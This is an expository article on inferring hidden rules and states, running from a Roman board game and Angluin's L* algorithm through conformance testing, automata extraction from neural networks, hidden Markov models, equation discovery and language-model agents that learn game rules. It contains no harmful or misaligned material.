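Archaeologists face the same problem with games whose players left no rules. A museum in Heerlen, the Netherlands, has a piece of limestone from the Roman town of Coriovallum. It is about 21 centimetres long, and its pattern of lines matches no known game. Crist, Piette and colleagues (*Ludus Coriovalli*, 2026) found that the surface is worn smooth along some of the lines, most visibly along one diagonal. Sliding glass or stone pieces would produce such wear. They then asked which rules would make players use that diagonal so much.

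The lines are imprecise enough to allow six different boards. Crist and colleagues took rules for two types of game from a database of traditional European games. In blocking games, a player tries to leave the opponent without a move, and in the other type, a player tries to get three pieces in a row. Combining the boards and rules produced 130 configurations. For each one, two copies of a standard game-playing program played 1,000 rounds against each other while the researchers counted how often pieces moved along each line. The researchers kept the configurations in which one diagonal got at least twice the average use, then compared each remaining pattern with the stone. Nine configurations fitted, all of them blocking games. Seven had four pieces against two, and each of the six boards had at least one of the nine.

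*AI simulation helps calculate the rules of an unknown Roman board game* (2026), a statement from Antiquity, which published the study, presents it as showing that the stone was a game board and that Europeans played blocking games centuries earlier than previous evidence had shown. The paper more carefully calls a game board the most likely interpretation. It doesn't entirely rule out others, such as a mason's guidelines partly smoothed away, and it notes that untested rules might produce the same wear.

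The agreement among the nine is also weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 130 configurations, 112 were variations on a single blocking game, the Scandinavian haretavl, so nine drawn at random would all have been blocking games at least a quarter of the time. The match with the worn diagonal is better evidence, but it depends on the simulated players as well as the rules. The programs are designed to play as well as possible, while people also play for fun and have habits, such as favouring one side of the board. Crist and colleagues expect the difference to be small in games this simple. They took their candidate rules from games that people wrote down in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, so they could not have tested a Roman game of a kind that had died out by then.

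## Learning a hidden machine by asking it questions

An observer who has the system at hand can test whether a move is legal by trying it, which archaeologists studying a Roman game can't do with its original players. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that uses such trials to find the smallest finite-state machine that behaves like the system. It needs far fewer trials than testing every sequence would.

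The learner asks two kinds of question. In a membership query, it picks a sequence of moves and asks whether it belongs to the language. In the counting game, this means asking whether the player may stop after those moves. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine. It receives either confirmation that the machine is correct or a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the machine and the system differ. Angluin called a source that answers both kinds of query a minimally adequate teacher.

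Anyone who can operate a system can answer membership queries about it. Equivalence queries are much harder to answer, and they cause most of the practical trouble with L*.

### The observation table

L* keeps its results in an observation table. The rows are histories, the columns are continuations, and each cell records whether the player may stop after that history followed by that continuation. The upper part holds the histories the learner uses to represent states, and the lower part holds the same histories with one more move added. By the Myhill–Nerode argument, histories with different rows lead to different states. Equal rows show only that no continuation tried so far separates the two histories.

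The learner proposes a machine once the table meets two conditions:

- The table is closed if every row in the lower part also appears in the upper part. If one doesn't, some move leads to a state that has no representative yet, so the learner moves that history to the upper part.
- The table is consistent if any two upper histories with equal rows still have equal rows after the same extra move. If they don't, some continuation separates them after that move. The learner adds a column for the move followed by that continuation, and the two rows then differ.

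The proposed machine has one state for each different row in the upper part. The move x leads from the state of a history u to the state whose row matches that of u followed by x. Closedness guarantees that this state exists, and consistency guarantees that it is unique.

### A run on the counting game

The learner starts with the empty history and a single column, which records whether the player may stop at once. The player may stop at the start but not after a, so the row for a contains "no". No upper row contains "no", so the table isn't closed, and the learner moves a to the upper rows.

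| Part of the table | History | Stop at once? |
|---|---|---|
| upper | none | yes |
| upper | a | no |
| lower | b | yes |
| lower | aa | no |
| lower | ab | no |

This table is closed and consistent, and it gives a machine with two states. The first *a* moves the machine from "may stop" to "may not stop", where it stays. The learner's rule is now "the player may stop only if they have played no *a*", which fitted every record of fewer than three *a*'s.

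An equivalence query now returns the counterexample aaa. The learner adds aaa and all its beginnings to the upper part, then fills in the lower part to match. At this point it has only the first column of answers below:

| Part of the table | History | Stop at once? | Stop after one more a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper | none | yes | no |
| upper | a | no | no |
| upper | aa | no | yes |
| upper | aaa | yes | no |
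| lower | b | yes | no |
| lower | ab | no | no |
| lower | aab | no | yes |
| lower | aaaa | no | no |
| lower | aaab | yes | no |

In the first column, a and aa have equal rows. But adding another a to each gives aa, where the player may not stop, and aaa, where the player may. The table is therefore inconsistent, and the learner adds the second column. The table now has three different rows, which give the three-state ring. The next equivalence query confirms it. The whole run used 14 different sequences of moves and two proposed machines.

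### How many questions are enough

L* never proposes a machine with more states than the smallest correct one, because each state in a proposed machine has a different row, and any correct machine needs a separate state for each distinct row. Each counterexample adds at least one state to the next proposal. If the smallest correct machine has m states, the learner therefore makes at most m proposals.

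The original algorithm adds every beginning of a counterexample to the table, which is wasteful when the counterexample is long. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Oxford, describes a later variant that looks for the point where the proposed machine first went wrong. It replaces longer and longer beginnings of the counterexample with the short history that stands for the state the machine reaches after each one. In aaa, the first a stands for itself, so replacing it leaves aaa, where the player may stop. The two-state machine treats aa like a, so replacing the first two moves with a leaves the sequence aa, where the player may not stop. The machine therefore wrongly merges aa with a, and the remaining move, a, is the continuation that separates them.

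Binary search finds such a point in a counterexample of n moves with about log₂ n queries. For a machine with m states and k possible moves, the variant needs at most m²(1 + k) membership queries to fill its table and about m log₂ n to process counterexamples. With 100 states, two possible moves and counterexamples of up to 1,000 moves, the upper limit is about 31,000 membership queries and 100 proposals.

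Finding the smallest machine that fits a given set of examples is NP-hard because the examples have gaps. The observer has to guess which histories lead to the same state, and a bad guess may not cause a contradiction until much later. The task is easy when the examples include every sequence up to a sufficient length, but it becomes hard if even a small fixed fraction of them is missing. L* fills each gap with a membership query, so it compares complete rows and has no guesses to undo. L* does not break the encryption systems that Kearns and Valiant turned into machines, because a membership query to such a machine would amount to having the key holder decrypt a message of the learner's choice, and an attacker who knows only the public key can't do that.

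The learner needs counterexamples as well as the freedom to choose inputs. Suppose a machine with 22 states lets the player stop only after one secret sequence of 20 moves. Angluin proved in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) that a learner who gets no counterexamples may need 2²⁰ − 1 (1,048,575) queries, because each wrong guess rules out only one candidate. With counterexamples, the learner can propose a machine that never permits stopping, and the only possible counterexample is the secret sequence.

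### Replacing the teacher with tests

A real device doesn't provide counterexamples. If the system is a computer program, no general procedure can decide whether it is equivalent to a given finite-state machine. The learner can only test each proposed machine against the system and use any failed test as a counterexample.

In *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) worked out exactly which guarantee this gives up. They wrote L* in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, and separated two guarantees. If every counterexample is genuine, the algorithm finishes, and its machine is no larger than the smallest correct one. The machine is certain to be correct only if the teacher also never approves a wrong one. Tests preserve the first guarantee, since a failed test is a genuine counterexample, but they don't preserve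 the second. If L* ends with a wrong machine, that machine has too few states, because once the learner has found every state, its table also gives the right moves between them.

The simplest tests are random sequences. Angluin showed how many to use if the learner will accept a machine that is probably approximately correct. For a 99% chance that the final machine is wrong on at most 1% of sequences drawn in the same way as the tests, 530 tests are enough for the first proposal and 600 for the second, and each later proposal takes about 70 more than the one before. If no test has more than fifty moves, the three-state ring will pass them all even when the system is the variant that forbids stopping from the hundredth a onwards.

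Conformance testing uses planned sequences instead. The tester wants a set of tests that a system can pass only if it is equivalent to the proposed machine. Moore's theorem rules this out unless the tester assumes something about the system, usually a maximum number of states.

Vasilevskii and Chow independently devised a standard method that builds each test from three parts. The first part takes the system to a known state. The middle part is any sequence of moves. The last is a continuation that tells the proposed machine's states apart. To allow for e more states than the proposed machine has, the tester must try every middle part of e + 1 moves. For the three-state ring, the first part is empty, a or aa, and the last part is a. If the tester notes the response at every step, 3 × 2ᵉ⁺¹ tests are enough:

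| Extra states allowed for | Largest system covered | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 states | 6 |
| 1 | 4 states | 12 |
| 7 | 10 states | 768 |
| 20 | 23 states | about 6.3 million |
| 98 | 101 states | about 2 × 10³⁰ |

For a proposed machine with n states and k moves, and a real system with up to e extra states, *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives a worst-case total test length that grows as kᵉ⁺¹n³. The length therefore grows fairly slowly with the size of the proposed machine, but each extra state multiplies it by k. Choosing tests more cleverly can't remove this exponential factor, because the extra states might form a combination lock that leads to a wrong response only after one particular sequence of moves. The tester has to try every combination to rule that out. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) treats the number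 of extra states as a measure of how uncertain the tester is about the system.

A system that passes all the tests therefore either matches the proposed machine or has more states than the tester allowed for. This is weak reassurance about software, because a few extra bits of memory can add far more states than a tester can allow for.

Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, proved that some standard sets of tests establish more than this. For example, the 768 tests for the ring also expose any wrong system whose every state lies within seven moves of the start or of the state reached by a or aa. Such a system can have up to 511 states. The tests reach each of those states, use the continuations to match it to a state of the ring, and then do the same one move later, so they check every state and every move, however many there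 are. Vaandrager and Melse found this property in two well-known families of methods, including Vasilevskii and Chow's, but found counterexamples for three other prominent methods.

On this account, any error that survives the tests must involve a state far from the behaviour the learner has explored. Assuming that ordinary programming mistakes don't lie that far away seems more believable than assuming a limit of ten states. The tests give no protection against a deliberately hidden fault, or against the hundredth-a variant, which has a state 98 moves beyond aa.

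### Security protocols and the cost of a question

Engineers use these methods on software whose code they can't or don't want to read. For a communication protocol, an input is a type of message and the output is the program's reply. L* works for such machines too, but the table's cells hold replies instead of yes or no. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) describes how membership queries become tests run on the program and planned tests replace equivalence queries. Engineers then compare the learned machine with the protocol's standard and look for paths that shouldn't exist, such as one that skips a step in proving a user's identity.

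In 2015 Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll learned state machines of this kind from implementations of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Mascherbauer and Aichernig recount that learned machines revealed security flaws in TLS implementations. Learned machines also revealed violations of the standards in implementations of SSH, which people use to log in to distant computers. When a learned machine contains a suspicious path, an engineer can replay it on the real program to check for the flaw. Finding no suspicious paths is weaker evidence, because it depends on how thoroughly the program was tested.

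Time is often the tighter limit. Fujinami, Waga and colleagues (2025), in *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)*, note that a single input can take milliseconds on an embedded device and seconds in a simulation connected to real hardware. At one second per input, 31,000 queries of ten inputs each would take more than three days.

Fujinami and colleagues reduce the work of learning a system when engineers are assembling it from parts and can question each part directly. Three parts with ten states each can have 1,000 states together, but learning them separately means finding only 30. Their algorithm also works out which inputs each part can receive from the others, and skips behaviour that the assembled system never uses. In one of their examples, a part can handle many modes of a communication protocol, but the system around it uses only one.

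Another way to save queries is to give the learner advice in advance. Fica and Otop (2025), in *Active Automata Learning with Advice*, express this advice as rules for rewriting one sequence into another without changing the response. In the counting game, someone who already knew that b has no effect could advise the learner to delete every b. Eight of the 14 sequences in the run above contain a b, and each becomes one of the other six when its b's are deleted, so the learner can fill in the same table with six queries.

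Advice can also show that a proposed machine is wrong before anyone tests it. Suppose the learner knows that deleting aaa never changes the response. In the two-state machine, aaa leads from the start to a state where stopping is forbidden, but the empty history stays at the start, where stopping is allowed. The machine breaks the rule, so it is wrong about either aaa or the empty history, and one membership query shows which. Fica and Otop's algorithm checks every rule at every state in this way and asks the teacher to test the machine only if it passes. They report substantially fewer queries in their experiments.

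Wrong advice can make learning impossible. An observer who had seen only short games might advise that a second a in a row changes nothing. The two-state machine is consistent with that advice, so the learner submits the machine to the teacher, who returns aaa as a counterexample. The learner then looks up aaa, shortens it to a by the same advice, and concludes that stopping is forbidden after aaa, so it cannot use the counterexample.

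Some systems can't be questioned at length. According to *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026), this is true of language-model agents that operate live software, so the paper builds its model from two to ten recorded runs instead. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) also uses recordings of language-model agents, from which it extracts compact state machines to predict an agent's next step and whether it will fail. Both methods are passive and have the limits of any learning from records.

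### Extracting machines from neural networks

A trained network is easy to query. It responds quickly, it starts afresh for each input, and a researcher can look at its activations. Its outputs reflect the rules it has learned, which may differ from the true rules.

The best-known early method is for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each item. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav first published the method in 2018 and describe it in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* (2022). L* sends its membership queries to the network. For equivalence queries, the method divides the hidden states into a few regions and treats each region as one state of a rough second machine. It then follows this machine and the machine L* has proposed in parallel, trying short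 sequences before long ones.

If L*'s machine and the network disagree about a sequence, that sequence is a counterexample and L* continues. If one region corresponds to two different states of L*'s machine, the division may be too coarse, and the method splits the region. Examining the network's hidden states helps to find counterexamples, but the result still depends on a rough approximation of them.

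A transformer carries no hidden state from one item to the next, so Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied the method to the activations just before the output. They trained three small one-layer transformers on each of seven simple languages, with 10,000 sequences of 32 symbols. In training, the networks received the correct state of the target machine as the answer, which is more help than a next-item predictor gets. The test sequences were 100 symbols long.

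For six of the languages, the method recovered the target machine from 17 of the 18 networks, each time in a fraction of a second. But the correct machine was not always an accurate description of the network. One language tracks a player who moves left and right along three squares. All three extractions gave the correct machine, although the networks made their first mistake after only 77 symbols on average.

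The seventh language, Parity, consists of sequences with an odd number of ones. It is the counting game with a cycle of two instead of three. The networks were correct for about 17 symbols on average and did no better than guessing on the last ten of 100 symbols. Two of the three extractions nevertheless finished within a quarter of a second. The extracted machines agreed with the networks only about half the time on those last ten symbols. The search for counterexamples had covered short sequences, where the networks still followed the rule, and missed their failures on longer ones.

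Adriaensen and Maene also used extraction to check how other researchers train and score such networks. Networks trained only on legal sequences didn't represent the states from which no legal ending is possible. A common scoring method counts a sequence as accepted if the network classifies each symbol and the final stop as valid. A network that had learned the wrong language could still get a perfect score.

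Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) instead trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then extracted a machine from the recurrent network. Adriaensen and Maene object that the states of such a machine correspond to the recurrent network's activations, not the transformer's. This matters if the aim is to find out how the transformer computes, but matters less if the aim is only to predict its outputs and the recurrent network imitates it accurately.

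Language models give probabilities, which a yes-or-no machine can't represent. In *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) queried GPT-2, an early language model, to learn machines that include probabilities, while restricting the text GPT-2 could generate.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose a construction for a one-layer transformer. They first rewrite its attention exactly as a recurrent calculation, though this needs information about the last item from the start. They then fill a table of histories and continuations with the network's numerical outputs and find its rank, rather than counting its different rows. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. A weighted automaton attaches numbers to its moves and adds up the results over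 all possible paths, and it needs as many states as the rank. For the counting game, the rank is three if 1 stands for "may stop" and 0 for "may not".

If the rank is large or infinite, the method keeps only the most important part of the table, so the automaton is an approximation. Filling the table is the larger obstacle, because the table includes every history and every continuation up to a chosen length. With two possible moves and a maximum length of ten, it has about 4.2 million cells. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 items, the table would need about 6 × 10¹⁸ cells to cover histories and continuations of two items each.

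## Recovering noisy processes and physical laws

An observer who asks twice whether the player may stop after aba gets the same answer both times. In many other systems, chance affects the responses, so the observer has to work from frequencies instead of single answers. In physical systems, quantities such as position and temperature also vary continuously, so no table can list every history.

### Hidden states and beliefs

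Suppose a dealer has two coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B lands heads 20% of the time. The dealer picks one at random to start, and after each toss swaps it for the other with 10% probability. The observer sees only heads and tails.

This game is a hidden Markov model. Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, define such a model by its number of hidden states, the probability of starting in each one, the probabilities of moving between them, and the probability of each output in each state. The next hidden state depends only on the present one. If an observer can choose actions that affect the moves between states, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The Tiger problem, with its two doors and unreliable clues, is a POMDP.

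The observer can't see which coin is in play but can keep a belief state, a probability for each hidden state. After heads, Bayes' rule gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for B, so the probability of A is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. The observer then allows for a swap, which lowers the probability of A to 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74.

| Toss | Probability of A before the toss | Result | Probability of A given the result | After a possible swap |
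|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | heads | 0.800 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 0.740 | heads | 0.919 | 0.835 |
| 3 | 0.835 | tails | 0.559 | 0.547 |

A belief contains everything in the history that helps predict later tosses, so it is a state in the same sense as a remainder in the counting game. But each head in an unbroken run raises the probability of A to a new value, so an observer of a system with two hidden states can have infinitely many belief states. Researchers have looked for such beliefs in the activations of transformers.

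### Different coins, same statistics

Now suppose the observer has only a long record of tosses and wants to infer which coins produced it. A model with a third coin identical to A, or with the names of A and B exchanged, would fit the record as well as the true model. Zubia and Jansen treat such alternative models as trivial, and researchers usually exclude them by fixing the number of hidden states (here, the coins) and ignoring their names.

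If the dealer picked one of the two coins at random before every toss, the record would look like that of a single fair coin. A pair with one coin that lands heads 90% of the time and another that lands heads 10% of the time would produce the same statistics, so no amount of data could reveal which pair the dealer had.

In the original game the dealer usually keeps the same coin, which leaves more evidence. Adjacent tosses match 64.4% of the time. They would match equally often if one coin landed heads 90% of the time, the other landed heads 10% of the time, and the dealer swapped them with probability 27.5%. The two models differ on tosses two places apart, which match 61.5% of the time in the original game and 56.5% in the alternative.

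*Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that the statistics of three consecutive observations determine a hidden Markov model, except for the names of its states. *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models* (2015) requires, among other conditions, that no state's output probabilities are a weighted sum of the other states', and that no row in the table of moves is a weighted sum of the other rows. The dealer who picks at random breaks the second condition, since the next coin has the same probabilities whichever coin came before. *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States* (2015) shows that a model in which two hidden states have identical output probabilities has infinitely many equivalents of the same size if every move between its states is possible.

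There is probably no fast general test for whether a model has rivals, meaning other models in the allowed family with the same output statistics. Zubia and Jansen proved that a computer can always decide this using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the description. But they also proved that the strictest version of the question is coNP-hard, even for simply described families, so a fast method is as unlikely as one for an NP-hard problem.

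### States defined by predictions

An observer who can't determine the hidden states can define states by what they predict. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories in the same causal state if every possible future has the same probability after one history as after the other. This is the Myhill–Nerode grouping with probabilities in place of yes-or-no answers.

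For processes whose statistics don't change over time, Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the causal states predict the future as well as the whole history does. Any other set of states that predicts equally well must split the causal states into smaller ones, so it needs at least as much memory. A set that needs no more memory is the same as the causal states, except for histories with probability zero. A fair coin has one causal state and needs zero bits of memory, while a sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails has two equally likely causal states and needs one bit. "Causal" here means only that one kind of event regularly follows another, so finding the causal states doesn't identify the mechanism behind the process.

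The dealer's game has infinitely many causal states, because every belief gives a different chance of heads on the next toss. A predictive state representation describes each one with a few numbers. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) starts from an infinite table with histories as rows and continuations, called tests, as columns. Each cell holds the probability of that continuation after that history. If the table has rank k, the observer can choose k columns, called core tests, and calculate every other column as a fixed weighted sum of them. The probabilities of the core tests then serve as the state.

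For the dealer's game the rank is two, and "heads next" and "tails next" can serve as core tests. Their probabilities add up to 1, so the observer needs only the probability of heads, p. After heads, p becomes 0.9 − 0.128/p. After tails, it becomes 0.1 + 0.128/(1 − p). Starting from 0.5, two heads and then a tail give 0.644, 0.701 and 0.528, the same predictions as the beliefs in the table. The rule has no terms for the coins, and the observer can estimate its constants from the record of tosses.

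Unlike the probabilities in a hidden Markov model, the weights in such a rule can be negative, as one is here. Singh and colleagues show that predictive representations can therefore describe more systems. They cite a process of rank three that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can reproduce.

### Spectral learning and linear systems

The usual way to fit a hidden Markov model is to guess its probabilities and improve them step by step, but this can get stuck on a poor answer that no small change improves. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, avoid guessing:

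1. The learner counts how often each pair and each triple of observations occurs.
2. It puts the pair frequencies in a table and uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a table into independent patterns, to find its rank. With exact frequencies, the rank equals the number of hidden states.
3. From the triples, it calculates one matrix for each possible observation, which describes how that observation changes the state.
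4. It multiplies the matrices for any sequence to get the sequence's probability.

In the dealer's game, the pairs heads-heads and tails-tails each have probability 0.322, and the two mixed pairs each have probability 0.178. In a two-by-two table of these probabilities, the rows aren't multiples of each other, so the rank is two. If the dealer picked a coin at random each time, all four entries would be 0.25 and the rank would be one. With a limited record, sampling errors make it hard to tell a weak pattern from none.

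The method requires every hidden state to be a possible starting state, and its rank conditions closely resemble those for identifying a model from triples. Hsu and colleagues note that learning hidden Markov models is hard in general under cryptographic assumptions, and that their conditions exclude the deliberately hard cases used to show this.

The learned matrices predict correctly, but they differ from the true ones by an unknown invertible linear map (a change of coordinates). This limit is general, because two models give the same outputs exactly when such a map connects their reduced forms, as *Local Equivalence Problem in Hidden Markov Model* (2018) shows. A further step can sometimes recover the true probabilities, but Hsu and colleagues leave it out because they consider it generally unstable.

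They took part of their approach from linear system identification, which engineers use for machines with continuous inputs and outputs. In a linear system, the next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the present state and u is the input, and the output is Cx. Replacing x with Tx, for any invertible matrix T, gives a system with matrices TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹ that produces the same output for every input, so even unlimited experiments can't determine T. *Evaluation of Spectral Learning for the Identification of Hidden Markov Models* (2015) describes the standard subspace techniques, which find such a system without an initial guess.

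For a weight bouncing on a spring, one engineer might use position and velocity as the state, while another might use the present position and the position a tenth of a second ago. Their matrices differ, but both models give the same bounce frequency and decay rate, because those quantities don't depend on the choice of coordinates.

### Reconstructing hidden variables from one measurement

The second engineer never measured velocity. One reading doesn't show which way the weight is moving, but comparing it with an earlier reading does. Floris Takens proved that this also works for many nonlinear systems. *Stabilizing Embedology* (Eftekhari, Yap and colleagues, 2016) explains his theorem for a system that moves on an attractor, the set of states to which it keeps returning. The observer takes M successive readings of one quantity and treats them as the coordinates of a point. If M is more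 than twice the attractor's dimension, then for almost every smooth measurement these points trace out a copy of the attractor in which different states correspond to different points.

The theorem assumes that the attractor is a smooth, bounded surface without edges, that the motion on it is smooth and reversible, and that the readings contain no noise. Later work extended it to fractal attractors, such as the butterfly-shaped attractor of the Lorenz equations. Eftekhari and colleagues recreate the butterfly shape from one of the system's three variables.

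The words "almost every" allow for exceptions, such as the third variable of the Lorenz equations. The equations are symmetric, and this variable behaves identically on the two wings, so an observer who measures only this variable can't tell which wing the system is on, however many delayed readings they use.

The copy has the same dimension as the original attractor and the same rates at which nearby paths separate. But it can be so distorted that a small error in the readings becomes a large error in the state. The quality of the reconstruction also depends heavily on the delay, and *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) describes several methods for choosing it. For a steady oscillation that repeats every second, a reading from half a second ago is always the opposite of the present one and adds nothing. A reading from a thousandth of a second ago is nearly identical to the present one,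 and noise hides the difference.

### Finding the equations

A reconstructed attractor helps with prediction but doesn't supply an equation. Sparse regression tries to build one from a list of candidate terms. In the SINDy method, which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published in 2016, the observer records the system's variables and estimates how fast each one is changing. They then calculate the value of every candidate term, such as x, v, x² or xv, at each moment. They use regression to find weights for the terms, delete the terms with small weights and fit the rest again. This can recover the right equation only if the observer measured the right variables and listed the right terms.

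Symbolic regression builds formulas from operations such as addition, multiplication and exponentials, without needing a fixed list of terms. It changes the formulas at random and keeps those that best balance accuracy against length. Researchers have applied it to measurements of physical systems and to the predictions of a network trained on planetary orbits.

A damped pendulum shows how the wrong equation can be chosen. Let x be its angle in radians and v its angular velocity, and suppose its true acceleration is −4 sin x − 0.4v. A simpler rival is the equation for a damped spring, with acceleration −4x − 0.4v. Both equations have the same damping term, so the table compares only the other term, ignoring its sign.

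| Angle | Spring | Pendulum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4000 | 0.3993 | 0.0007 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 1.918 | 0.082 |
| 1.0 | 4.000 | 3.366 | 0.634 |

Suppose each estimate of the acceleration has an error of about 0.01. If the pendulum never swings beyond 0.1 radians, sparse regression will almost certainly return the spring equation, and its preference for few terms will favour this wrong answer. More readings in the same range help very slowly. Changing the spring's coefficient from 4 to 3.996 removes most of the difference between the equations, and the observer would need about 40,000 independent readings, spread evenly over the angles, to detect the rest. A single reading at one radian would be enough to tell the two equations apart.

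Assuming an acceleration error of 0.01 is also optimistic. Suppose the observer measures angles every hundredth of a second with an error of 0.0001 radians, and calculates the acceleration from three successive readings. This involves dividing by the square of the time step, so the error in the acceleration is about 2.4, six times the largest value in the first row of the table. Longer gaps between readings or smoothing reduce this error but can blur fast changes.

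### When the measured quantities are mixtures

An observer may also be measuring unknown mixtures of the quantities that matter, as when several microphones each pick up several voices. Independent component analysis is used to recover the sources by assuming they are statistically independent. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that this works for linear mixtures if the sources don't follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. With Gaussian sources of equal variance, rotating the sources changes their values but not the statistics of the data.

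If the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function, independence isn't enough to recover the sources, whatever their distributions. The mathematician Georges Darmois gave a construction in 1952 that shows why. Suppose we have a large set of people's heights and weights, and we replace each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentile has the same distribution at every height, so height and percentile are independent, and together they determine the original data. But we could also have started with weight and taken percentiles of height, or started with some combination of the two. Each choice gives a different pair of independent "sources", and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

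Extra information can remove most of this freedom. In a time series, the sources must be independent of each other across every time lag as well as at each moment. Alternatively, the observer may know which group, such as a country, each record came from. The same transformation must then produce independent sources in every group, and a percentile calculated from everyone's records will usually fail this test. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof that the observer can recover the sources, except for their order and a separate distortion of each one, if there are more groups than measured quantities and the sources' distributions vary enough between groups. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) lists time segments, class labels and experimental conditions as suitable grouping variables.

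The groups can also come from interventions, which are deliberate changes to the system. Interventions also help identify causes. If two Gaussian quantities have a linear relationship, passive data fit "the first affects the second" and "the second affects the first" equally well, but an observer can find out which is true by changing each quantity and watching the other.

Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that many neural networks for generating data assume Gaussian hidden variables, so they have the rotation problem as well as the nonlinear one. Such a network may produce realistic data, but its hidden variables needn't correspond to the real sources.

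### Language models that propose mechanisms

Interventions are often expensive, and there are too many possible mechanisms to search through them all. Two projects from 2026 use language models to suggest mechanisms worth testing.

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, uses the language model only to propose candidates. The rest of the program fits each candidate to the data, weights the candidates by Bayes' rule, and picks the experiment for which their predictions differ most. If even the best candidate predicts badly, the program prompts the language model for more candidates.

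In a chemistry benchmark, Murphy's program had to predict the rate of an enzyme reaction from seven inputs, such as temperature and acidity. It received three measurements and chose 22 more. It needed fewer experiments to predict well than a rival system that combined a language model with PySR, a symbolic regression program. The comparison covers only the 115 of 171 attempted runs in which the rival could be scored at every stage. The initial candidates in Murphy's program include nine standard mechanisms, and the benchmark consists of nine standard mechanisms and 48 compound ones, so a good starting list may explain part of the advantage.

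Murphy scores how well a system predicts new experiments, rather than whether it recovers a unique true mechanism, because interventions can have similar effects under different hidden mechanisms. Formulas found after 15 measurements show the difference. For one reaction, Murphy's program returned the true law multiplied by three unnecessary factors, and still passed the benchmark's accuracy test. The rival returned a product of powers, including temperature to the power 25.8, and failed. For another reaction, whose true rate was a power of the concentration, Murphy's program returned a formula that levels off at high concentrations and failed, while the rival passed.

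Another benchmark tested predictions of blood glucose in simulated diabetic patients. Each patient has 13 hidden quantities, but the program's models could have at most six. These models still predicted the effects of new meals and insulin doses better than SINDYc, a version of SINDy for systems with inputs. A model can therefore be useful without matching the system's internal structure. Its score is evidence of how well it predicts experiments like those in the test, and Murphy acknowledges that a finite set of tests doesn't establish what causes what.

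*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) presents Pinductor, a system for games with hidden states. A language model writes a program that specifies how the game starts, how actions change the state, what the player sees and what earns a reward. Pinductor then runs many simulated copies of the hidden state through a recorded game and gives more weight to those whose predicted observations resemble the real ones. This approximates the belief update in the dealer's game. The language model then revises the program using a score and a list of the worst mismatches.

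Pinductor has no access to the hidden states, but it gets a description of the task and a list of what a state contains, such as the player's position and any object the player carries. It learns from ten demonstrations, chosen to cover informative parts of each task, and three games of its own. On five small grid-navigation tasks, it did about as well as an earlier system that had access to the hidden states during learning. On one of these tasks, a single attempt by the language model won 8% of games, compared with 83% for the full method.

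It did worse on a block-stacking game, winning 60% of games while the earlier system won all of them. Six and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the difficulty of inferring the state during play, and the rest to a single rule that specifies what the gripper does at the edge of the row. The demonstrations don't determine this rule, so the language model has to guess it, and playing the game doesn't reliably correct a wrong guess. When Six and colleagues sent the language model the same request fifty times, it returned an exactly correct model of the game 36% of the time.

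## Discovering a game's rules by playing it

Pinductor, the system that wrote programs for grid games, started with a description of each task. People who play an unfamiliar video game without a manual start with less information, and have to work out both its aim and its rules by pressing buttons and watching what changes. Researchers now set the same problem for agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly observes an environment and chooses an action.

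*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as having two unknowns. The function T gives the next state for each state and action, and the condition G is true of a state when the agent has succeeded. The agent knows which actions are available and sees the result of each one, but it has to discover T and G by acting, in as few actions as possible. Each action gives the agent information but also changes the state of the game, so trying a move it is unsure of may lose it a life or use up its fuel. L*, by contrast, can query any sequence and then start again.

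### Early results with hidden rules

Language models were poor at this kind of inference until recently. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on three kinds of hidden rule: short programs that turn a list of numbers into a single number, formal languages such as "some A's followed by the same number of B's", and an economic formula for how much a person values a basket of goods.

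GPT-4o first received between 2 and 100 random examples of each rule. Its answers improved up to about ten examples and then levelled off, while Bayesian inference programs kept improving as they received more. In a second test, GPT-4o started with ten examples and kept improving when allowed up to 50 queries of its own.

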